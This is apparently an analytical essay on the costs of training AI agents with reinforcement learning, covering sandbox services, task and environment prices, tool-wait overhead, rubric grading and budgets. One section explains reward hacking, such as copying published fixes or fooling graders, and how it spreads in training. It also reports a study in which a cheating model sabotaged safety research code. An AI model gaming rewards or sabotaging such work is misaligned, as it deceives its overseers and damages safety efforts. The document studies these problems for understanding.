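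Training a model on mathematics problems requires little more than questions and known answers, but training an agent also requires software for it to work in and a reliable way to grade what it does. As GPU work gets cheaper, these expenses make up a larger share of the total cost.

### The parts of a software task

*Sandman* (2026) describes a service for running such tasks. Each task contains a description of a fault, a code repository fixed at a particular version, a set of tests, and an image from which the system creates a sandbox with the right software installed. The policy runs commands and edits files in the sandbox over many turns. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them to a clean copy of the repository in a second sandbox and runs the tests there, so nothing else the policy did in the first sandbox can affect its score. A group of 16 attempts therefore uses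 32 sandboxes.

Passing the tests shows only that a program does what the tests check. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass, with some better designed than others. A developer who cares about design can have a second model read the changes and score them against a written guide, called a rubric.

Developers can collect software tasks automatically, but most candidates are unusable. According to SemiAnalysis, SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks, started from 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 repositories. Filters kept changes that the maintainers had accepted, that affected more than one file and that came with tests. A language model wrote installation instructions for each, and the pipeline ran the tests before and after the known fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards and nothing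 else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the candidates. Another method is to plant bugs in working code and keep those that make a test fail, which produces many tasks from one repository.

DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $4.9 million and $49 million, while the GPU time for R1's whole RL stage cost $294,000. Public code is much cheaper, but competitors can use it too, and the fixes may already be in a model's pretraining data. SemiAnalysis believes that some failed start-ups have found buyers because they owned private repositories.

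### What developers pay for tasks

Most of the published prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews. SemiAnalysis supplied the price of an ordinary website replica.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |

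Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, so its price is spread across them. Over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 website adds $1,500. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites for its ChatGPT agent and can reuse them for later models.

Tasks become less useful as the model gets better at them. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of attempts at the start of training, and one suggested dropping a task at about 70%. Very hard tasks also need large groups of attempts. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 has a 28% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, and the developer has to pay another expert to try it.

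Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that high prices for tasks make sense because the computing spent on each task is also expensive. They assume 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task in one run, or $2,400 if the task is used in five runs. At that total, spending $240 more on checking each task pays for itself if it lowers the share of useless tasks by 10 percentage points.

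Their company, Mechanize, sells environments. Their estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero used 16, which would cut the lifetime cost to $600. Microsoft AI's 128 answers per problem would raise it to $4,800. The $15 is also a retail price. By the 2N and 6N rules, the 64 attempts would cost about $40 for a model with 35 billion active parameters on H100s at 13% utilisation, and $360 at 1.4%. These figures exclude attention, which would add a lot at this length. If the compute costs much less than $2,400, the general argument still holds, but it justifies spending less on each task. A developer can also limit the waste by first making a few attempts at each task.

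For the largest companies, environments are still a small expense compared with computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, or about $250 million a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The environments would come to about 2.5% of that, though this compares a budget under discussion with actual spending on all kinds of computing.

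Other reported sums cover expert data of every kind. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, reportedly had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models (茄子, 2026, in the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, citing The Information). Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Neither report says how much of the money went to RL environments.

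### Running the sandboxes

Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, and a long rollout occupies one for a long time. In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert reproduced Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of a production run.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
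| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Contest programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

The number of sandboxes open at once equals the rate at which rollouts start multiplied by how long each one lasts. A system that runs 100,000 software rollouts a day, at 93 minutes each, has about 6,500 sandboxes open at any moment. This is why Beam's training needed so many virtual CPUs.

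Memory usually runs out first. If programs need more processor time than a machine has, they all slow down, but a machine with full memory cannot open another sandbox. *VenusRL* (2026) identifies memory as the main limit on how many sandboxes fit on a machine. A sandbox for an agent that operates a desktop may hold a browser, a display server and several applications. *BunshinRL* (2026) puts the memory for each such sandbox at 4 GB, so a batch of 256 rollouts needs about 1 TB. The 6,500 sandboxes above would need 26 TB if each used the same amount.

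Large numbers of sandboxes also fail in ways that small numbers do not. Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tried running 960 rollouts at once through a commercial sandbox provider. Some sandboxes never started and others took an hour to start. With 96 rollouts the system was stable but used the GPUs inefficiently. The cause was a limit on their account, which the provider later raised, but they could not identify it while the training was running. The policy can also cause failures, for example by creating a million files and exhausting the sandbox's memory.

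### GPUs that wait for programs

The model sits idle while a program runs in the sandbox. *ObsSpec* (2026) reports that tools took 47.1% of the time an agent spent on terminal tasks and 21.2% of the time it spent on reasoning tasks where it could run code. *VenusRL* points out that many training systems schedule whole rollouts and don't track these pauses, so a waiting rollout keeps its place in the generation batch. If pauses take up 47% of each rollout's time, nearly half the places in the batch are idle on average.

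The usual way to reduce wasted GPU time is to run more rollouts than the GPU can serve at once, so that some generate while others wait for tools. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a system built this way. In the first section's example, 300 rollouts generate at once. If each rollout spends 47.1% of its time on tools, keeping 300 generating requires about 570 in progress (300 / 0.529). The developer has to pay for more memory, because each of the extra 270 rollouts needs a sandbox, and its KV cache has to stay in memory or be rebuilt when the tool finishes.

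*ObsSpec* uses a small model to predict a tool's output, so the policy can start on its next action before the real output arrives. If the two outputs match, the system keeps the work. This speculation shortened rollouts by 9 to 11% on terminal tasks, where tool delays averaged 1.7 to 3 seconds. It saved no time on the reasoning tasks, because the agent called tools only three or four times per rollout and a more accurate predictor took too long to run. *BunshinRL* limits a similar technique to the slowest rollouts, because speculation itself uses processors and memory.

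Asynchronous training lets the trainer keep running during part of the delay, but it cannot remove the delay. *Sandman* notes that a rollout waiting for a sandbox still occupies one of the system's slots, so slow sandboxes reduce the number of rollouts the system completes.

### Grading work that no program can check

A test suite can score a repaired program in seconds or minutes, but no such test can decide whether a legal memo is sound. Lambert says that developers rely heavily on language models to grade such work, and Chen and colleagues list these graders among the causes of slow rollouts.

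The amount of compute that grading adds depends on how the grader works. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8N FLOP. A grader of the same size can read the token for another 2N, which adds 25%. If the rubric has ten criteria and the grader rereads the whole transcript for each, grading takes 20N per token, two and a half times as much as generation and training together. Reusing the KV cache from the first reading avoids most of that. Showing the grader only the finished work does too, but then the grader cannot check how the model arrived at it. A grader that reasons at length before scoring also adds its own slow generation.

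People still write most rubrics. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers who teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, if a lawyer spent three hours writing a task and its rubric and a colleague spent one hour checking them, the task would cost $1,600, within the range that Barber and Denain report. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so most of its customers' money pays for expert time.

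Rubrics bring back some of the human labour that automatic checking had removed. But each hour of that labour covers more answers than it did for InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked individual answers, because a rubric can score every attempt at its task. With 64 attempts in each of five runs, the $1,600 comes to $5 per attempt.

Laboratory science has no such saving, because every attempt may need a new experiment. SemiAnalysis estimates that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. If each attempt needed one $500 experiment, scoring 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000.

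### Paying for faulty scores

A grader that accepts bad work costs more than its price suggests. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, as the most important quality of an environment. For example, a model might find a published solution online or look up the fix in a later version of the repository. One founder said checking a grader against such tricks takes many rounds of revision.

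A trick that fools the grader can become common during training even if it is rare at first. Suppose 98% of attempts are honest and succeed a fifth of the time, while 2% use a trick that always works. The average reward is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.216. The trick's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average, is 1 − 0.216 = 0.784, while the average advantage of an honest attempt is 0.2 − 0.216 = −0.016. Training therefore makes the trick much more common and slightly discourages honest attempts. Reward rises as it would in a good run, so the developer may keep paying for some time before anyone notices. Model graders can be fooled in the same way, much as reward models were.

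The damage can also spread beyond the training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model documents about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it by RL in real programming environments that they knew were exploitable. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to its reward. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose exploitable environments, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

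The repairs they tried differ greatly in cost. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts improved the model's behaviour in chats but left problems in agent tasks. Adding a line to the training prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable costs almost nothing and reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%. But the model still cheated on nearly every task, so it learned little about programming from the computing spent on training. Teaching it those skills requires better graders and, usually, another training run.

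Developers can also watch for cheating as it happens. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring a model's reasoning adds about 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference. If generation takes two thirds of a run's GPU-hours, as in the first section's example, monitoring all of it would add about 13% to the total.

### Who can afford it

Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach of most groups, as pretraining had by early 2023. He thinks enough funding could solve the problem. As evidence, he notes that the leading companies now devote a large share of their compute to post-training, run rollouts that last for hours, and use long contexts, model graders and monitoring. This shows that matching them is expensive, but not how much a smaller group needs to build something useful.

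Barber and Denain's interviews give him some support. The founder of one environment company said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer SFT because large RL systems are hard to build. The price of a task is also the same for everyone, so it takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Non-exclusive licences help, as do the environments that Prime Intellect publishes for anyone to use.

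Chen, Parker and colleagues argue the opposite in *Thomson*, based on a project at Thomson Reuters, the information company. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that could already reason and follow instructions, and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work. The team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000.

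| Benchmark group | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

The improvement in law is solid evidence for their case, and it matches expert judgments. In legal comparisons, experts preferred Thomson's answers 57% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 33% of the time. The overall average is less convincing because two of its 24 benchmarks, political neutrality and long context, account for just over half of the gain. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

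Further training made the model slightly worse at coding, and it finished 17.5 points behind Opus 4.8 and 27 behind Kimi K3. Coding is also where the leading developers run some of their longest rollouts and buy the most environments, so Thomson's weakest results are in the area that best supports Lambert's argument.

The $450,000 is about 1% of the total cost of development, which Chen, Parker and colleagues put at about $40 million, including staff, experiments, domain experts and suppliers. Most of that went into research and infrastructure that Thomson Reuters can reuse, so a second model should cost much less. A bank or a large publisher could afford such a project, but few university groups could. The $40 million excludes the training of Qwen3.5, which Alibaba paid for, so other institutions can take the same approach only while somebody keeps releasing strong open-weight models.
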